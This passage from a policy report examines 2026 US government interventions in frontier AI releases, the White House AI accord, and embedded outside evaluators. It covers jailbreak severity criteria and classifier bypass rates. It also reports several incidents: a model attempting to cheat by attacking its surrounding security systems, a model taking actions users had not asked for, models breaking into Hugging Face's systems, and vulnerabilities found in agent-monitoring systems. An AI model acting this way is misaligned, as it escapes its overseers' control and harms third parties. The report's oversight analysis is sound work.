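Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It also raised the exemption for informational materials. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a start-up in a fast-moving field could not recover lost time (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over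 losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026).

Anthropic was more conciliatory. It had publicly objected to the order on the first night, but it responded to the suit by thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly. At the time, it was negotiating with Lutnick's department and had filed confidentially a few weeks earlier to sell shares to the public.

Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company dropped its case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said afterwards that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). The court never ruled on that question. Commerce could send the same kind of letter to another developer, which would still not know whether it was lawful.

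### The terms for lifting the controls

Lutnick restored access to the less protected model first. His letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, remained under the full restriction. This order makes sense if officials cared most about who the users were, because they could check a list of cyber defenders but not the general public.

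Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress in addressing the risks but did not explain how. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown had met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a less active part. People familiar with the talks said this had reduced the friction, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026).

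The letter of 30 June set broader terms. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity in order to get the controls lifted. Lutnick could reimpose them if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

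In its own announcement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with company engineers to help the testers. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, to let them test the fixes, and to share its reports on attackers with them before publication. It offered staff and computing power for joint research.

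Much of what Anthropic promised extended work it already did voluntarily, and some of it is clearly useful. It is better to find a flaw in a model's safeguards by testing before release than to find it three days afterwards. But Anthropic made these promises while the government was keeping the company's best products off the market, and they cover models that did not yet exist. The terms do not define what counts as a sufficient change of circumstances, set an end date or give Anthropic a way to contest a decision that it has broken them.

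Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's announcement of Fable 5's return, in which he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. No statute required his approval for an American company to offer a model to Americans, but in practice Anthropic could not do so until he gave it, which is what critics mean by de facto licensing.

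At the House hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward for testing. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they did not follow the path in Executive Order 14409, which the order calls voluntary.

Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His company, Anthropic, objected to how Lutnick had used such a power, without a statute, a published standard or an explanation. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and took it as a reason for Europe to depend less on American models.

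### What the new safeguard fixed

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier, a smaller AI system that checks conversations and blocks certain requests, blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

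The figure applies to one known technique, so it says little about the next one. Repetition also matters. If a safeguard blocks each attempt with a probability of 99%, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic can notice an account that keeps trying and close it. That is why the company combines classifiers with monitoring and had begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. A high blocking rate gives these other defences time to work.

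The improved classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Moussouris had predicted in June that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, because they need to find the same flaws attackers do.

As a precaution, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the company's view, Amazon's researchers got requests within the margin past the safeguards, but not dangerous ones. An outsider who knew only that someone had bypassed a safeguard could not tell which kind of request had got through. Bypasses within the margin will become more common as it widens, so a cautious developer may have more jailbreaks to explain than a careless one that blocks less.

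### A scale for jailbreaks

Developers and governments had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak when Amazon made its report. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an outline with four criteria on 30 June.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
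| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

The first two criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. The June dispute over Fable 5 can be read as a disagreement about the first two, capability gain and breadth. Anthropic would score Amazon's finding low on both, while the officials who claimed that it opened the full abilities of Mythos would score it high. A joint test against other models could have settled the disagreement over capability gain in a few days, and trying the technique on a range of harmful tasks would have largely settled the one over breadth.

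Neither side said much publicly about the other two criteria, though they affect how urgent a response is. A modest flaw that anyone can use immediately may deserve a faster response than a serious one that only a few specialists could reproduce.

The comparison with weaker models will probably cause arguments. It is sensible for a single decision, but the standard falls as the market advances. A jailbreak that scored high in June could score low a year later because several rivals had released equally capable models, even though the danger to a hospital's network was the same or worse. California's SB 53 rules out that kind of comparison.

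Anthropic's example for the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It promised to begin emergency measures as soon as it confirmed such a case. Officials responsible for those systems would want action well before that point. The outline did not yet give the intermediate classes, explain how to combine the four scores, or specify who would do the scoring when a developer and the government disagreed.

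Anthropic also set up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and a programme for outside researchers to submit them. It described the scale as unfinished and wanted the eventual rules written into law for all frontier developers. The scale would help officials and companies discuss the next jailbreak in the same terms, but it did not specify a score at which a developer should withdraw a model or a government could order it to do so.

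## GPT-5.6: a release staged at the government's request

OpenAI had its next flagship model, GPT-5.6, ready while Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline. The White House asked OpenAI not to release the model to everyone at once, so on 26 June 2026 the company gave it to about 20 organisations. The public got access on 9 July. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

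GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The limit covered all three. OpenAI described Terra as about as capable as GPT-5.5, which was already available, so limiting Terra probably did less for safety than limiting Sol.

### Two White House offices and a list of customers

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Under Executive Order 14409, the heads of both offices only advise on the framework for new models, and the framework was still five weeks from completion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic's models, discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

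The same source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) describes a worry that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find flaws in software. The request did not surprise OpenAI, which had been showing officials what the model could do since before Fable 5 went offline.

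Accounts of how customers got access differ in their wording. According to Quartz, Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". In public, OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) gives the company's fuller explanation that it sent names and officials gave feedback, with more customers to follow a week later.

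All three descriptions could fit one procedure. If an official objects to a name and OpenAI then leaves that customer out, feedback and approval are the same in practice. None of these accounts mentions a customer that officials rejected, so officials may have accepted the whole list. In its announcement, OpenAI did not name the partners or explain how it had picked them. The partners used the model through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex, and the model was also available through Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock.

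### Below the Critical threshold

After its own tests, OpenAI rated all three models High, one level below Critical, for cyber-attacks and for biological and chemical risks. It rated them below High for AI that improves itself.

The cyber rating depended on whether Sol could complete an attack alone. In tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google's Chrome, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not assemble them into a working attack without help, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). On ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws that Anthropic and CAISI also use, Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text.

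"Mythos-like" and "below Critical" are therefore compatible. Anthropic had also placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber tiers. The British institute's later results support OpenAI's rating too, since Sol never succeeded on the Zero Energy network, where both Astra models did.

OpenAI acknowledged some of the rating's limits. The rating covered what Sol did alone under the conditions tested, and the company warned that benchmarks cannot capture every way of combining a model with other tools. By August OpenAI had GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that refuses security researchers less often. OpenAI's own researchers used it to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could chain together to escape the browser's protective sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Experts working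 with the model could evidently get further than Sol did by itself in June.

### 700,000 hours of automated attacks

OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, or about a month of computing on 1,000 such chips. Outside experts also attacked the safeguards, and continued during the preview. The GPU figure measures the effort put into the search, but not how many jailbreaks it found or how hard the remaining ones are to find.

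OpenAI trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. Classifiers also scan the model's answers as it generates them. If a classifier detects a likely violation, the system can pause while a larger model checks the conversation to determine whether to withhold the answer. Suspicious activity can also trigger a review of the customer's other conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that some of this activity is harmless, and users can send a blocked request to a weaker model instead. The card lists this conservative approach among its six main points, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6* does not include it in its list of the June version's main points. OpenAI may have tightened the safeguards during the preview, or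 only given them more prominence.

Most of the improvement came from the layers around the model. With those layers off, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. In cyber jailbreak tests that OpenAI ran later, Sol refused 59% of the requests and Astra refused 91.5%.

A list of approved customers reduces the risk that a criminal or a foreign agency will use the model. It does much less to stop the model from overstepping while working for an honest customer. The system card reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though it rarely did so. OpenAI later gave Sol very hard hacking exercises in a simulation where it could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed that test after its models broke into Hugging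 Face's systems in July, so officials could not have seen the result when they chose to limit GPT-5.6 by customer.

### Why OpenAI agreed

OpenAI objected to the arrangement in the announcement that put it into effect. It did not want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default", because such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend networks. Altman's memo called it "not our preferred long term model".

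The point about defenders has some merit. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and the company expected that advantage to narrow as models improve. Each week of restricted access therefore took away some of the time when defenders could benefit most. But the delay was short, and a staged release can give defenders access first. Outsiders cannot judge whether this one did, because the partners' names are secret.

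OpenAI said it complied because it considered a limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", while it helped officials develop a repeatable process for later models. This reasoning only makes sense if OpenAI thought refusing would put the wider release at risk. At the time, Anthropic's two models had been offline for two weeks.

### From preview to launch

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, according to Axios, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, who stayed to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. Late that night, OpenAI announced a public launch for Thursday, 9 July. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that all three models then became available in ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

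CAISI published nothing about its findings. The news outlet Transformer considered the centre's role in the delay peripheral. That fits Axios' account if CAISI ran the tests and other officials made the decisions. Before the preview began, Altman told staff he hoped to release the model a "couple of weeks later", and the preview lasted 13 days. Either the tests found nothing serious or OpenAI fixed the problems within the time it had already allowed. There is no public example of a change that resulted from the government's testing.

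### A request, a condition or a permission

The White House rejected the phrase "green light". An official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official added that testing and meetings with government experts are voluntary.

Requests, conditions and permissions are easy to confuse here. A developer can refuse a request and risk only an official's displeasure. Officials impose a condition when they tie compliance to something the developer wants and they can withhold, such as a contract or the end of an existing restriction. A developer needs permission when acting without approval would bring a penalty. Which of these applied to GPT-5.6 depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused and released the model to everyone on 26 June.

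OpenAI would have broken no known law, so the White House was right that it did not legally need permission. But Executive Order 14409, which the official cited to support this, left export controls intact. Lutnick had used them against Anthropic two weeks earlier, and he was now asking whether the whole government had approved OpenAI's model. Nobody has reported that anyone threatened OpenAI, but Altman would have known about the export controls anyway.

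The limit on the launch was therefore formally a request, but OpenAI treated it much like a condition, accepting a small release so as not to jeopardize the wider one. The vetting of customers was closer to requiring permission. The government's index of withheld records shows that officials began clearing partners on 25 June, the day before the preview. This does not contradict the White House's denial, which concerned the public launch, because officials can decide which customers get a model early without claiming power over its general release.

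The end of the preview is harder to classify. If OpenAI had promised to wait until officials were satisfied, it in effect needed their permission to end the preview, but if it had promised only to hold a preview and listen, it could choose the date itself. The text of the request would probably settle this, but neither side has published it.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had already argued that the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules since Mythos. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from repurposed legal powers, according to Roytburg and Nolan. Ball's description fits GPT-5.6 better, because officials did not publicly invoke any legal power in this case.

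### Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI and Google both staged their next major releases, but neither company said that the government had asked it to.

| Model | First users | Wider release | Government's known part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners, 26 June | 9 July | Asked for the limit and vetted customers |
| GPT-6 Astra | Members of OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, 3 September | Promised "in the coming days" | Heard of the delay from OpenAI and received the model for review |
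| Gemini 4 Argon | Members of Google's Fairwind Program, 30 September | 13 October | Received early access from Google |

OpenAI acted before the government did with Astra, slowing the model's development in August because it might be Critical. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's September announcements present the safeguards and the limits on advanced cyber functions as the company's own decisions.

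OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers and developers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the wait annoyed users and that Altman apologised.

The more dangerous model thus had the shorter planned preview. OpenAI had already spent several weeks strengthening Astra's protections, and officials had finished their framework by then. The officials may have reviewed the model before the launch instead of during it. The length of a preview is therefore a poor measure of how worried anyone was.

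Google's release looked more like GPT-5.6's. Google first gave Argon to members of Fairwind, a programme it had launched four weeks earlier for selected cloud customers, government agencies and security companies. It said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access and would gather testers' feedback before a wider release, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google at first set no date for a public release.

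The restricted stage lasted 13 days, the same as OpenAI's. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) then announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google left out users of its free service, as Digital Trends notes in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

Google had its own reasons for a staged release, since it was worried about misuse and Anthropic had set the example in April. A developer may also plan a preview because it expects officials to ask for one, and outsiders would see the same result. In the government's records, officials' messages clearing partners continue until 17 September, ten weeks after GPT-5.6 reached the public, so officials must have vetted early users for at least one other model, which the index does not name. The last message came two weeks after Astra's launch and two weeks before Google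 announced Argon.

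## The White House accord of September 2026 and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 the administration got six companies to promise how they would oversee their advanced models in general, whereas officials' intervention over GPT-5.6 had concerned a single launch. The companies' leaders met President Trump for lunch and signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company the White House lists as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which sell access to frontier models through their cloud services, did not sign.

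The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the term in the accord does not refer specifically to future systems that are smarter than people. In an executive order signed the same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term wherever the law allows. He also told officials to draft a legal definition for Congress within 60 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring cites a poll in which 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

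### Four promises and no penalty

All six companies made the same promises. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that stop models from hacking or gaining access they should not have.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes them if they don't.
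3. An independent external auditor who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

Companies had already promised the White House external security testing in 2023. The auditor in the new accord checks the company's controls as well as the model. A model might pass every test before launch while the company's system for catching misbehaving agents fails every week, and only a check of the controls would reveal that failure.

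The accord contains no penalty for breaking a promise. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories agreed only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law, and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its charter gives it 120 days to write a report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. One question is whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the task force began work, it told the companies to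 report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

El Cronista found nothing in the early announcements that gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. The companies still had reason to take the warning seriously, because Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, called Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a Pentagon memo.

### The December deadlines

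The accord set no dates. The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed some, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
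| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

These commitments are easier to check than the original promises, but they require little. A company can meet the second deadline by signing a contract on December 31, and the auditor has no deadline to finish. The auditor may also have little to audit at first, because the minimum standards are due a month later. The last commitment is weaker still, because each company "will aim to" have its committee meet, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

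In the accord, the companies agreed to meet regularly to write the standards themselves. Crowell & Moring thinks this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The companies could also settle on a level of caution that suits all of them.

### METR at Anthropic

Two of the six had started bringing in outsiders before the December meeting. In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access so they could report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Evaluators who work on a developer's premises in this way are called embedded evaluators.

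Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the first team came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' risk assessments. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that outsiders can read the evidence and publish their conclusions.

Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

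Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in this tier have no protection against delay, because the company can withhold approval. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

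Anthropic seems to have agreed to these terms only after an argument. Reuters reported that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries the Reuters report, includes Anthropic's reply that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions.

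There is good evidence that outsiders find things employees miss. METR lists an exercise from March 2026 in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported a similar result after three weeks at OpenAI.

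### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge of employee-like access on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo tests models for covert misbehaviour, Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire develops tools for reading what happens inside a model.

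| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's risk teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
| METR at OpenAI | Unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent report, subject to redactions |
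| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and employees | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
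| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, can also teach it to cheat. METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it will examine. But it had proposed a much broader survey, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". METR and OpenAI plan a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not decided what it will cover.

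The assessors have published the most informative accounts of the terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce expects to return early in 2027 with broader access.

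The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because outsiders have no other way to examine those models. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors will know more than the public does.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) particularly emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how a redaction affects the conclusion.

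Conversations with employees have a stricter rule. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer says that staff often ignore a certain alarm, but OpenAI won't confirm this and the records don't show it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Interviews and messages matter because they reveal problems an assessor would not have known to ask about. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet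 set standards for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in the principles it published in September, also asked for time to fix what assessors find before the findings are published. Such a delay is standard practice for software flaws, and it is sensible here when a report describes a working way round a safeguard. It is harder to justify when assessors find that the company ignored its own rules, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

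Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Both criticisms are right, and the second also matters for the accord. OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the accord, but Goodfire's work looks more like technical help than an audit. METR's planned review of OpenAI's monitoring would come closest to what the accord describes, but its scope is not yet settled.

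### What makes an auditor independent?

Payment is the easiest thing to check. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR takes no funding from companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*, but it does accept free use of the companies' models for testing. METR can afford to refuse the funding because donors committed about $71 million in six months.

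Under a quite different arrangement, Anthropic will pay Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test new models and safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. A harsh report could therefore lose Accenture a client and embarrass an important supplier. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

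An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, and that METR's people are too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant would normally have to step aside after living with or dating someone at the audited firm.

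Gyges wrote his criticism a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms. Those terms include no veto, which addresses part of it, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how access to company records can affect an outside auditor's report. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company invited researchers from METR and Redwood to investigate for two days. The visit grew to six days over three trips, and the researchers got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after pointing out gaps.

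OpenAI redacted non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers stood by their conclusions and praised the access they eventually got, but they disclosed that, in drafting and redacting, they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to write more gently, even without any threat from the developer.

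They also had more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes them admitting that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement is much worse than a human researcher's. More time and staff would help with that problem, but stronger publication rights would not.

AI companies choose and pay their outside assessors, just as other companies choose and pay their financial auditors. But US law requires listed companies to file audited accounts, limits what else an auditor may sell to the same client, and lets a public oversight board inspect and discipline auditors. If a company won't show its auditor the books, the auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion, and the company then has trouble with regulators and investors. If an AI company restricts an assessor, the result is a paragraph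 about limitations in a report that the company had no legal duty to commission.

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Crowell & Moring report that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. Until such rules apply, the most useful protection is probably an assessor's right to tell the public what it could not see, which METR, Apollo and Transluce have all secured. Readers can then discount a favourable report from an assessor that saw very little.

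### Taking a broken promise to court

The accord has no penalty, but companies that make public promises are subject to laws against deceiving customers and investors. Crowell & Moring mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Securities and Exchange Commission and state attorneys general among those investigating alleged harms from AI, but do not describe a claim based on the accord. Anyone assessing such a claim would have to rely on the general law.

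Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It has used this power for years against companies that broke their privacy promises. For a first violation it can usually get an order but not a fine, but a company that later violates the order can face a large penalty. Facebook settled a privacy case in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

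The FTC's clearest case under the accord would be against a company that told customers an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had. A case over Altman's pledge of employee-like access would be weaker. OpenAI has not delivered that access, but its assessors have described the limits in detail, so the company could argue that nobody choosing ChatGPT today is being misled. The FTC would also have to show that consumers cared. A promise to "aim to" hold a meeting would be hard to build a case on because it is almost impossible to break.

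The FTC also looks unlikely to sue. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the deadlines, and the president has praised the companies for policing themselves. Private citizens cannot sue under section 5. State attorneys general can bring cases under their states' consumer-protection laws, and some of those laws also let customers sue, usually if they can show a loss.

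Under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule in federal securities law, a company is liable if it knowingly or recklessly makes a false or misleading statement of fact that would matter to an investor. Investors who sue must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. Missing the 31 December deadline would not be fraud in itself, because a promise counts as false only if the company did not mean to keep it. But a company that announced in January that an auditor was at work, when it had hired nobody, would be making a false statement of fact. Courts often dismiss vaguer assurances, such as a commitment to safety, because they think no sensible investor would rely on them.

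The rules are tougher for a company selling shares to the public for the first time, as Anthropic has been preparing to do. Investors can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document, including one about the company's auditors, without proving that the company intended to deceive them. The damages would still depend on the fall in the share price, not on any harm the model had done to other people.

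California's SB 53 fits the accord better than either body of law because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If OpenAI or Anthropic wrote the accord's controls into its framework, the state's Attorney General could sue over a breach, but a company can avoid that by leaving the controls out of its framework.

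The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has already sued an AI developer over safety. In November he sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. As ITPro describes it, his complaint is about those incidents and OpenAI's internal culture, not the accord.

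## How practice binds developers: the cases compared

Officials invoked a legal power against a developer in only two of the eight cases, but developers changed how they tested or released models in several of the others too.

| Case | Who decided | Evidence | What was published | Legal power | Time taken | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI's tests | Developers, on both access and release | AISI's own tests | Detailed results for some models | None | Days to several weeks per model | Network defenders got warnings; no release is known to have changed |
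| CAISI's tests | Developers on access, the White House on publication | CAISI's own tests | Reports on Chinese models, almost nothing on American ones | None | Halt of about six weeks for Chinese models | Product improvements that NIST has not described |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | Defense Secretary Hegseth | A contract dispute, no failed test | Announcement on X, later court records | Two procurement laws | Seven days from ultimatum to signed designation | Pentagon and its contractors had to stop using Claude in defence work |
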